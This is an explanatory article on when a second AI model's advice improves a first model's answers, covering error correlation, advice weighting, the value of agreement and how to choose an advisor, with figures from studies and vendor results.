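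When the advisor is more accurate than the first model, the same formula puts the best weight on the advice at 1 once r reaches sA/sJ, so the first model should drop its own estimate. A cheap model that consults a much stronger one may well be in this situation. Its answer improves a lot, but it is no better than the stronger model's own answer.

A negative weight means moving away from the advice. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain when this makes sense. If the errors are strongly correlated and the advisor's are larger, an advisor whose estimate is above the first model's has probably overestimated in the same way but by more, so the truth is probably below both. However, they don't recommend relying on negative weights. When r is close to 1 and the error sizes are similar, a small mistake in measuring r or the error sizes greatly changes the calculated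 best weight. Setting negative weights to zero often gives better forecasts, although zero is rarely the ideal cut-off.

Weights calculated to be optimal on past data often do poorly on new data, a long-standing puzzle in economic forecasting that *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) discusses. A developer with a few dozen past consultations is probably better off with a rough weight than with one calculated to two decimal places.

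Consulting more advisors helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for the number of independent opinions that N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)·r)

If opinions correlate at r = 0.2, ten of them are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 5. At r = 0.77, ten opinions and a thousand are both equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues caution that the number of equivalent independent opinions describes the variance of an average and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

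Disease forecasters have run into this limit. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining the 28 models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub would have improved accuracy by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated. The actual improvement was 34%.

### Estimates on either side of the truth

Psychologists often explain the benefit of averaging without using correlations. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) uses the term bracketing for two estimates that fall on different sides of the truth. The judge in the Suez Canal example said 1905 and the advisor said 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so their errors were 36 and 39 years in opposite directions, and the average is off by only a year and a half.

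If the advisor had said 1908, that would also be 39 years off, but on the judge's side of the truth. The average would be 1906.5, which is off by 37.5 years, exactly the average of the two errors. When both estimates are on the same side of the truth, averaging does no better than picking one of them at random. It does better when they bracket the truth, so over many questions it beats the average judge as long as some pairs do. Larrick and Soll found that many people wrongly think an average is only as accurate as its average contributor.

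The more strongly two estimates' errors correlate, the less often the estimates bracket the truth. If estimates follow a bell curve centred on the truth, two independent ones bracket it half the time. The rate falls to 44% when their errors correlate at r = 0.2, and to 22% at r = 0.77. The game show contestants and their advisors bracketed the truth only 20% of the time. The two models that left out the refunds could bracket the right total only if one of them made a separate error of more than $1,140 in the opposite direction.

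### How far off the weight can be

A judge rarely knows how accurate the advisor is, let alone how the advisor's errors correlate with its own. It therefore matters how far the judge can be from the right weight on the advice before the advice does harm.

Soll and Larrick (2009) compared two simple strategies, averaging two people's estimates and choosing whichever one seems better. Which strategy won depended on how much the two people differ in accuracy, how likely the judge is to notice the difference, and how far their information overlaps. Averaging won in most situations. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) summarise the exceptions in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. Choosing wins when one person is much more accurate and the judge can easily tell who it is, and its advantage grows if the two share a bias, because averaging then has little error to cancel.

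But in Soll and Larrick's experiments judges used neither strategy more than 30% of the time, instead moving some other fraction of the way toward the advisor's estimate. Bednarik and Schultze calculated how well such weighting works when judges misjudge the difference in accuracy by various amounts, assuming independent, unbiased errors. They found that it can work well even when the misjudgment is fairly large. If the judge's errors are 50% larger than the advisor's, for instance, weighting beats plain averaging even when the judge over- or underestimates the difference in ability by 50%. Averaging is better when the difference is small or hard to detect.

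A poorly chosen weight w still beats ignoring the advice if it is above zero and below twice the best weight. The average squared error is a parabola in w with its lowest point at the best weight, so at twice that weight the error is the same as at w = 0. Any higher weight makes the estimate worse than ignoring the advice.

With an equally accurate advisor whose errors are not perfectly correlated with the judge's, the best weight is 0.5, and any partial move toward the advice helps. This fits Yaniv's finding that his judges lost little by discounting advice. For the less accurate advisor in the table at r = 0.77, the best weight is only 0.13, and any weight above about 0.26 does harm. The average weight of 0.39 from the meta-analysis of advice experiments would raise the typical error from 10 to about 10.15. Some discounting is therefore a sensible precaution when the advisor may share the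 judge's mistakes.

### When an answer is right or wrong

Between "fix the rounding" and "subtract the refunds" there is no midpoint. For decisions like this, a consultation can change the outcome for the better in only one way: the first model is wrong, the advice is right, and the first model adopts it. It can do harm in only one way as well, when the first model is right, the advice is wrong, and the first model adopts it anyway. In all other cases a right answer stays right and a wrong one stays wrong. The gain in accuracy is therefore

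(share wrong × correction rate × uptake of right advice) − (share right × rate of wrong advice × uptake of wrong advice)

The correction rate is the share of the first model's errors for which the second model's advice is right. The rate of wrong advice is the share of the first model's correct answers for which the second model's advice is wrong.

In an invented example, the first model gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right by itself and 200 wrong. The advisor gives right advice on half of the 200, and the first model adopts 70% of it, which corrects 70 answers. The advisor also gives wrong advice on 10% of the 800, and the first model adopts 30% of it, which makes 24 right answers wrong. The net gain is 46 tasks, or 4.6 percentage points.

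Suppose the first model's errors are framing errors and the advisor usually accepts the framing, which lowers the correction rate from 0.5 to 0.05. The advisor then gives right advice on 10 of the 200 wrong tasks, and 7 of them are repaired. Consulting the advisor still spoils 24 tasks, so it now lowers accuracy by 1.7 points. With these figures, it breaks even at a correction rate of 24/140, or about 0.17.

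The break-even correction rate depends heavily on the first model's accuracy. If the first model gets 95% of tasks right instead of 80%, and the other figures stay the same, the correction rate has to reach 0.81, because there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. *Correction and Corruption* (2026), which studies the same trade-off, gives a limit on how much damage repairs can offset. At 95% initial accuracy, even an advisor that repaired every error would lower overall accuracy if it spoiled more than one right answer in 19.

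*Correction and Corruption* also shows how much the result depends on which model advises the other. On 500 problems, the model Llama 3.2 answered 419 correctly by itself. When it was shown a Mistral model's worked solution to each problem, it corrected 32 of its 81 errors but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 errors and spoiled only 10 right answers, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. That is 1.4 points higher than Llama scored alone. When the advisor is the stronger model, a designer should compare the pair's accuracy with the advisor's own.

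Other researchers have published formulas similar to the gain formula. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) expressed a model's accuracy after self-correction as a weighted sum of two rates, one for its right answers and one for its wrong ones. Such formulas usually combine the quality of the advice with how often the model follows it. Separating the two is useful because they need different fixes. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers wrongly rejected 18 correct ones but changed only three of them to wrong answers, because it returned the same answer in the other 15 cases. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, its accuracy would have dropped below its score without any review.

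An advisor asked to look for faults may give wrong advice more often than the assumed rate of 0.1. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models checking another model's output reported 771 real errors and 1,988 that weren't there. These figures count findings, not tasks, so they can't go directly into the formula, but a first model sorting through such a list needs to be good at rejecting wrong advice.

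The first model may be worst at rejecting wrong advice when the two models make similar errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) models how a language model combines its own view with an outside answer. In that account, if two advisors are wrong equally often, the model adopts more errors from the one whose errors resemble its own likely errors. A shared blind spot would then lower the correction rate and also increase the uptake of wrong advice. The worked example changes only the correction rate, so it may understate the loss.

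### An overall gain can hide the framing errors

An advisor with an overall correction rate of 0.5 may do far worse on framing errors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 of the 200 errors are framing errors and 140 are slips or gaps in knowledge. The advisor gives right advice on 3 of the 60 and 97 of the 140. The total is still 100 of 200, so the consultation still gains 4.6 points. But at 70% uptake, it repairs only about two of the framing errors. Their share of all errors rises from 30% before the consultation to about 38% afterwards, even with the 24 newly spoiled tasks counted among the other errors, because the advice repaired nearly half of the slips and knowledge gaps.

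The same calculation can show which groups of tasks are worth a consultation. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) uses it this way for a system that repairs its answers to financial questions. If repair corrects a fraction f of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction d of the right ones, it improves accuracy only when the share of wrong answers exceeds d/(f + d). In the invented example, f is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and d is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so consulting helps when the first model is wrong on more than about 8% of tasks. If the correction rate is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the threshold rises to 46%.

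If the first model decides for itself when to ask, each half of the formula must also be multiplied by the chance that it asks. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) includes such a factor for models that revise an answer only when their confidence is low. Suppose the first model asks on 60% of the tasks it would get wrong and 20% of those it would get right. With the original figures, the gain is 3.7 points instead of 4.6, for 280 consultations instead of 1,000. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the first model has doubts about its errors. An agent that has settled on a wrong diagnosis may have no doubts, in which case 60% is much too high for the errors that matter most here.

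### What agreement is worth

Often the advisor simply agrees. The first model's answer doesn't change, so the gain formula counts nothing, but the agreement may still affect how far the first model or its developer trusts the answer. The participants who saw estimates selected to match their own became more confident for no good reason. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the confidence that agreement actually justifies:

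chance right, given agreement = (share right × agreement when right) / (share right × agreement when right + share wrong × agreement when wrong)

Suppose the first model again gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right, and an advisor agrees with 80% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The advisor agrees 640 times when the first model is right and 10 times when it is wrong. Agreement therefore raises confidence in the first model's answer from 80% to 640/650, or about 98%.

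Another advisor might read the first model's reasoning and tend to go along with it, agreeing with 95% of the right answers (760 tasks) and 80% of the wrong ones (160 tasks). Its agreement raises confidence only to 760/920, or about 83%. All of these rates are illustrative. How much agreement raises confidence depends on the ratio between the two rates of agreement, which is 16 for the first advisor and about 1.2 for this one. An advisor that approved everything would have a ratio of 1, and its approval would not raise confidence at all.

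The first advisor's figures are what one would expect from an independent model that answers five-option questions correctly 80% of the time. Such an advisor agrees with 80% of the first model's right answers. When the first model is wrong, the advisor is also wrong 20% of the time, and if it is equally likely to choose any of the four wrong options, it picks the same one in a quarter of those cases. It therefore agrees with 5% of the first model's wrong answers.

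So agreement is strong evidence mainly because there are usually many ways to be wrong. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves a version of this for repeated answers to the same problem. A wrong answer can reach high agreement only if most of the errors are the same mistake. If there is a single systematic misreading, even unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. A framing error can easily be such a misreading, since many readers of the script would think of the rounding explanation first. Errors on some multiple-choice questions also concentrate on one answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

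The two advisors' objections are about equally reliable. The first advisor disagrees on 350 tasks, and the first model is wrong on 190 of them, or 54%. The second disagrees on only 80, and the first model is wrong on 40, or half. An objection from either is a good reason to look again, because it raises the chance of an error from 20% to about 50%. But the second advisor objects to only 40 of the 200 errors, so a developer who sees how often its objections are justified could greatly overestimate how reliable its approval is.

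The developer also can't judge how much agreement is worth from how often the models agree. The first advisor agrees on 65% of all tasks. An advisor that agreed with 60% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones would also agree on 65%, but its agreement should lower confidence in an answer from 80% to 74%. To find out which kind of advisor is being consulted, the developer has to check its verdicts on tasks with known answers.

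## Choosing an advisor whose errors differ

According to GitHub's documentation, running Rubber Duck on a different model from the first effectively gives the user "two independent perspectives on the same problem". Calling the perspectives independent is a much stronger claim than saying the models share fewer blind spots. Models from different companies can still misread the same tasks, and their agreement is then weak evidence that they understood the task.

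A designer usually has three options. The first model can advise itself in a fresh session, without the transcript of the earlier work. The advisor can also be a stronger model from the same developer, as in Anthropic's tool, or a model from another developer.

### Measuring shared errors on one's own tasks

To compare candidate advisors, a designer needs tasks with known answers, preferably from the agent's real work. The first model and each candidate answer every task without seeing each other's answers. In this invented example, the designer uses 200 tasks with four answer choices each, and the first model gets 160 right.

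| | First model again, fresh session | Stronger model, same developer | Equally strong model, another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 152 | 156 | 138 |
| Only the first model right | 8 | 4 | 22 |
| Only the advisor right | 8 | 24 | 22 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 28 | 12 | 10 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Advisor's accuracy | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Correction rate | 20% | 60% | 55% |
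| Error correlation | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Same answer among joint errors | 88% | 75% | 56% |
| Overall agreement | 90% | 84% | 74% |

The correction rate is the number of tasks that only the advisor got right, divided by the first model's 40 errors. For answers that are either right or wrong, the error correlation is

r = (b − eJ·eA) / √(eJ(1 − eJ)·eA(1 − eA))

where eJ and eA are the error rates of the first model and the advisor, and b is the share of tasks that both get wrong. If the errors were unrelated, b would equal eJ·eA. The first model and the other developer's model are each wrong on 20% of tasks, so unrelated errors would coincide on 4% of them, or 8 tasks. They actually coincide on 18, so b is 0.09 and r = (0.09 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.31.

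When both models are wrong, different answers produce a disagreement that someone may investigate, while identical answers look like confirmation. In the example, the fresh session would confirm 28 of the first model's 40 errors, and the other developer's model would confirm 10. In open-ended work, someone has to decide what counts as the same answer. For framing errors, they should compare the diagnoses, because two patches to the revenue script could differ in every line and still both be attempts to fix the rounding.

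Overall agreement, the share of tasks on which two models give the same answer, is easier to measure because it needs no answer key. But it counts shared right answers as well as shared errors. If errors are unrelated, two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of tasks, while two that are each right 60% of the time agree on only about 41%. A designer who picked the advisor that agreed least would therefore tend to pick a bad one. A model that guessed at random among four answers would agree with the first model on only a quarter of the tasks.

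A low error correlation alone doesn't identify the best advisor either. The other developer's model has the lowest correlation in the table, but the stronger model corrects slightly more errors and contradicts far fewer right answers. If the first model again adopts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, its accuracy rises by 7.8 points with the stronger model as advisor, 4.4 with the other developer's model and 1.6 with the fresh session.

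Comparing an advisor's correction rate with its overall accuracy helps to separate how capable it is from how much its errors differ from the first model's. An advisor whose errors were unrelated to the first model's would be right as often on the tasks that model got wrong as on all tasks. The stronger model is right on 90% of all tasks but only 60% of those the first model got wrong, a gap of 30 points due to shared errors. The gap is 25 points for the other developer's model and 60 for the fresh session.

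With only 40 errors to test on, a measured correction rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 69%, so a designer with these results couldn't yet tell which advisor corrects more errors. The designer would need more tasks that the first model gets wrong, because tasks it gets right don't add to the sample of errors.

The fresh session is worth measuring even if nobody intends to use it, because the same model gives different answers from run to run. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports a code review by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Opus in which each found defects that the other missed. But neither model reviewed the code twice, so some of the differences may have been variation between runs, as the paper acknowledges.

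Mistakes in the answer key can make models look more alike than they are, because two models that give the same right answer are both marked wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for this in their study of numerical estimates and flagged 5.5% of the questions. Removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so the key was not the main source of shared error.

Chance is also a crude baseline for judging how often two models give the same wrong answer. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time, but on some questions almost all models that err choose the same wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead uses other models as the baseline. For each pair, it calculates how often the remaining models' wrong answers to the same question match, then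 checks whether the pair matches more often than that.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They compared every pair of models within each of two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's, 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042. On HELM, where each question has four options, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

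Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models' errors more alike. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by another 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more on HELM, where the errors of two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than those of two average models, compared with 5 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models may match more often because more of the questions they still get wrong have a tempting wrong option.

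Choosing a different developer helped, but on HELM it had a small effect compared with accuracy, and designers generally want accurate advisors. Models from different companies may also be related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

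The average error correlation of 0.77 cited in the previous section comes from Spiro, who studied forecasts instead of multiple-choice answers. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

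The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed the 154 questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. Surprising events can't explain all of the shared error, because the site's human forecasters had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, but some of their advantage may come from having later information. Each model came from a different developer, so the study can't show whether two Claude models' errors would have been even more alike.

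These models are old, but there is little sign that newer ones err independently. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56 on average. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

### Asking many models and taking a vote

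If one advisor might share the first model's mistake, a designer could ask many advisors and take the majority answer, but this can be less accurate than asking the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models from at least 11 companies on 305 four-option questions. The majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

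The best model beat a vote that counted every model equally. Weak voters do little harm to such a vote when their errors are unrelated. The models were right 75% of the time on average, and fifteen models with that average accuracy and unrelated errors would produce a majority for the right answer about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 84% of the time, and shared errors account for most of that gap.

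The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers but no vote can extract them. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because fifteen models picking options at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of the questions.

Overall agreement can mislead, as another of the paper's findings shows. When the paper grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, the strongest ones ended up together regardless of developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Gemini was right on 90.5% of the questions and Opus on 86.9%, so they had to agree on at least 77% even if they never made the same mistake. The grouping mostly reflects shared right answers, so it is a poor guide to whether the two would correct each other.

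Average correlations between pairs of models can also make a large group of advisors look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations. The gap remained when the comparison included only one model from each developer. Almost all models seem to get some of the same questions wrong, and adding advisors does not help with those.

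### Does another developer mean different errors?

Models from different developers usually also differ in size and ability. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, separated some of these differences. They gave 300 factual claims to two Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, a Gemma model similar in size to the larger Qwen, and a Nemotron model. Every model received the same evidence for each claim and classified that evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it, conflicting or insufficient.

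The larger Qwen model and Gemma had the most similar errors, although they come from different developers. Their error consistency was 0.78. Like the error correlation above, this measure corrects for the agreement that two accurate models would show anyway. Both models were wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two Qwen models had an error consistency of only 0.52. They were both wrong on 88 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 65.

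Like Gemma, the larger Qwen often rated evidence as insufficient when human fact-checkers had accepted it. One claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smaller Qwen accepted it as support, while the larger Qwen and Gemma rated it as insufficient because the names were missing. The instructions required evidence for the whole claim, so this strict reading is defensible. But it differed from the fact-checkers' standard, and models from two developers had arrived at it separately. No other study in this section shows anything closer to a shared framing error.

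Three studies allow a comparison between running the same model again, changing to another model in the same family and changing to another family.

| Study and measure | Same model again | Same family | Different family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič: correlation of numerical errors | 0.91 | no detectable difference from other pairs | 0.59 for all pairs of different models |
| Pavlíček and colleagues: error consistency | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.78 |
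| Hossain and colleagues: error correlation, frontier models | – | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The 0.83 in the second row comes from comparing one answer from the smaller Qwen with the majority of five more answers from the same model. The rows use different measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. In the first two rows, errors become noticeably less alike when the second answer comes from a different model. Choosing that model from another family rather than the same one has no consistent further effect. In the small open-weight models that Hossain and colleagues also studied, the correlation within a family was 0.08 lower than between families on one data set and 0.19 higher on another.

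Some pairs of models from different developers come close to independence. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviation scores of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks correlated at only 0.12, whereas those of eight other models correlated at 0.90 on average. Claude and Gemini also deviated least, which may partly explain the low correlation, since chance can affect small deviations more. Spiro found a correlation of 0.74 for an older Claude and Gemini. The difference suggests that correlation depends heavily on the models and the task, so a designer has to measure it rather than look it up.

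### When the advisor reviews a solution

In most of these measurements, each model answered alone, whereas an advisor in a consultation step usually sees the first model's work or plan.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models judge solutions on nine sets of tasks, ranging from Sudoku and mathematics to factual questions. One model solved a problem, and another read both the problem and the solution and judged whether the solution was correct. The experiments used 37 open-weight models, 21 of them in the main comparison. The main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions its reviewer accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Accuracy could improve by at most this much if the first model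 kept trying until the reviewer accepted a solution.

Gains were smallest when a model reviewed its own solutions, somewhat larger when it reviewed solutions from another model in its family, and largest when it reviewed solutions from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also compared the text of solutions from 12 of the models. The more the first model's solutions resembled the reviewer's own, the more often the reviewer accepted the first model's wrong solutions.

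Lu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards solutions that resemble the reviewer's own. But the reviewer may be unable to detect the error. If it would have made the same mistake, its solutions will look similar and the mistake will look like a correct step. Hiding who wrote a solution might reduce favouritism, but it can't reveal a mistake that the reviewer would also make.

The results are stronger evidence for choosing a different model than for choosing a different developer. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although the same company makes both, so some of their cross-family pairs contain two models from the same developer.

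Another look by the same model may add little because some models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96% of their solutions, and DeepSeek models did so in 73%, compared with 1 to 2% for two older families. The models that already checked themselves gained almost nothing from reviewing their finished solutions.

Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic than for factual questions. Checking a mathematical or logical solution can be much easier than finding it, whereas checking a factual answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Some wrong diagnoses are similarly easy to check. An advisor that would never have thought of refunds could still work out that rounding is too small to be the cause.

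A model may also favour text by other models from the same developer. In *CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative writing, a GPT model overrated text by other GPT models, relative to human ratings, about as much as it overrated its own. We don't know whether this also happens when models review code or plans, but a stronger advisor from the same developer could be lenient towards the first model's work for the same reason.

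### One review by each of two models

*When Does a Second Model Help?* directly compared the fresh session with other developers' models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 samples, consisting of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and planted five errors in each, 150 in all. The reviewers were Opus 4.6 itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

One fresh-session review by Opus found 56 of the errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh-session reviews by Opus found only 64, or 42.7%, so GPT-5.4 was a better choice than Opus for the second review.

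The different developer may not explain the whole gain. GPT-5.4 also found more errors alone, and on the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors while the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it errs differently, because it is better at this kind of review, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no GPT model at Opus's level and no stronger Claude model.

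The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, suggest that difference alone is not enough. Gemini shared 37% of its findings with Opus, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4, while two Opus sessions shared 52%. Reviewers were scored on a scale that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were real. Opus scored 28.6 in a fresh session where it saw only the finished piece. Gemini scored lower, with 27.0 under the same condition and 24.0 when it could also see the original request.

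The figures for the two pairs also depend on which runs are combined. Three fresh-session runs by Opus found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found between 44.7 and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus reviews found between 30.0 and 42.7%. The headline numbers are the top of each range, but the ranges don't overlap, which makes the mixed pair's advantage more believable. A program matched findings to planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand. This could have lowered Opus's count, because Opus wrote many of its reviews in English while the descriptions of the errors were in Korean.

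The best reviewer may depend on the kind of work. On code, Opus in a fresh session scored 40.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2, but on the tutorials GPT-5.4 scored 42.1 and Opus 24.5. These differences were not tested for significance in the paper. Using another developer's model also had a drawback. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the outside reviewers' false findings came from gaps in their knowledge, and most of these were objections to a tool or feature that the reviewer wrongly treated as nonexistent.

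GitHub's published results for Rubber Duck leave the same question open. GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as the advisor on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large programming problems from real projects. The pair closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. On problems that involve three or more files and normally take at least 70 steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone, and on the hardest problems it scored 4.8% higher.

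These gains are useful, but GitHub reports no results for Sonnet advised by Opus or another Sonnet session, or for GPT-5.4 alone. If GPT-5.4 is better than Sonnet at these problems, much of the gain may come from its greater ability rather than from its different errors, and Opus might have given equally good advice. The pair also scored below Opus alone, so a team that can afford Opus for the whole task has a simpler alternative.

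### The case for a stronger advisor

A much more accurate advisor has to correct some of the first model's errors, however similar the two are. In the invented example, the stronger model is wrong on only 20 of the 200 tasks and the first model is wrong on 40. Even if all 20 of the stronger model's errors were also errors of the first model, it would still be right on the other 20. Its correction rate therefore can't fall below 50%. In general,

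correction rate ≥ 1 − eA/eJ

If the two models are equally accurate, the right-hand side is zero, and the advisor can help only if their errors differ. An advisor from another developer is not guaranteed to make different errors unless it is also more accurate. This is the best argument for using a stronger advisor from the same developer, as Anthropic's tool does.

Anthropic's results fit the argument. With Opus 4.6 as its advisor, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in nine languages, and cost 11.9% less per task. The gain was far larger for the much weaker Haiku 4.5 on BrowseComp. A bigger difference in ability leaves the advisor more errors to correct, although the two results come from different benchmarks.

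The comparison for Sonnet is complicated because it ran alone with thinking on, but ran with the advisor with thinking off and extra instructions on how to use the advisor. Turning thinking off would probably lower Sonnet's score, so the advisor may have contributed more than 2.7 points. It may also account for some of the cost saving. Anthropic recommends that developers test the first model alone, the advisor alone and the pair on their own tasks. The announcement doesn't give results for Opus alone on its own tests, so readers can't tell how far the pair fell short of Opus.

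Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models' errors hardly correlated with those of small open-weight models (0.07), but the small models chose the better response only about two thirds of the time. Suppose a first model gets 920 of 1,000 such choices right and asks a small model for advice. The averages imply that the small model would be right on about 44 of the 80 errors but would contradict about 304 of the 920 right answers. A second frontier model with an error correlation of 0.56 would be right on only about 32 of the 80 errors, but would contradict only 32 right answers. In principle the small model could help correct more errors, but the first model would have to be very good at telling right advice from wrong to benefit from it.

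Pavlíček and colleagues found a case where a weaker-looking advisor helped. They tested a procedure in which some models proposed quotations from the evidence and another model, the auditor, judged what each quotation showed. If the procedure reached a verdict, that verdict replaced the one a single model had given. For the larger Qwen, the procedure helped most when the smaller Qwen was the auditor, raising the number of right verdicts from 156 to 186 out of 300. A Gemma auditor raised it to only 177. The two Qwen models complemented each other, although they came from the same developer, because the larger one decided too rarely and the smaller one decided more often. But the smaller Qwen working alone also got 186 claims right, and it took much less time.

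A designer can separate the effect of differing errors from the effect of capability by comparing two advisors that are equally accurate on the designer's own tasks, one from the first model's developer and one from another developer. If the one from the other developer has a clearly higher correction rate, its errors differ more from the first model's. If no such pair exists, the designer can reasonably compare instead how far each advisor's correction rate falls below its accuracy. When a stronger advisor from the first model's developer and a slightly weaker one from another developer have about the same correction rate, the weaker one still has an advantage because it usually confirms fewer of the errors it fails to correct.

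### Wrong answers and wrong framings

None of these studies planted framing errors or counted them separately. Kim and colleagues, Spiro, Hossain and colleagues, Lu and colleagues and the Colombian law benchmark scored answers to questions that somebody else had already framed. Pavlíček and colleagues did too, although the bacon case shows that models and people can still differ on what a question requires. *When Does a Second Model Help?* planted factual mistakes, contradictions and missing functions in finished work, and its reviewers' task was to look for faults.

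GitHub and Anthropic measured whether whole tasks succeeded, so an agent that misunderstood the problem would have failed. Neither reports how many of the additional successes began with a misunderstanding. GitHub describes three problems that Rubber Duck caught: a scheduler that would have exited without running any jobs, a loop that overwrote its own results, and new code that stopped writing a value that three other files still read. By GitHub's account, the agent was working on the right problem in all three cases, but its plan or code was faulty.

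To check whether a candidate advisor would make the same framing error, a designer can give it the owner's complaint and access to the shop's files, but not the agent's transcript, and record the first cause it proposes.

The guarantee for stronger advisors also depends on how often the advisor makes this particular kind of error. In the example, the stronger model makes half as many errors overall as the first model. If most of that advantage comes from fewer slips, and the stronger model blames the rounding as often as the first model does, its guaranteed correction rate for this mistake is zero.

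## Deciding whether the advisor sees the first model's conclusions

An advisor that would have blamed refunds if it had worked alone can still adopt the revenue agent's mistake after reading the agent's answer ("rounding caused the error"), the reasoning behind it, or a question based on it ("Which rounding rule should the script use?"). A developer can withhold this material, but the advisor then also loses any correct information it contains.

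### Reviewers that give up right answers

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. One model wrote a draft containing its reasoning and an answer. A second model, the reviewer, received the question, the draft and its own copy of the evidence, and gave the final answer. The evidence, such as the relevant paragraphs or a full description of a database, was always sufficient to answer the question, so the reviewer never had to take a fact from the draft. An advisor doesn't give the final answer, but the experiment is still evidence about what a second model believes after reading a first model's work.

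Each reviewer answered the same questions under three conditions:

- Hidden: the reviewer saw "N/A" or a similar placeholder instead of the draft.
- Shown: the reviewer saw the draft as written.
- Reversed: another model had rewritten the draft to reach the opposite verdict, so that a right answer became wrong or a wrong one right. The rewriting kept the step-by-step format and 60 to 73% of the wording.

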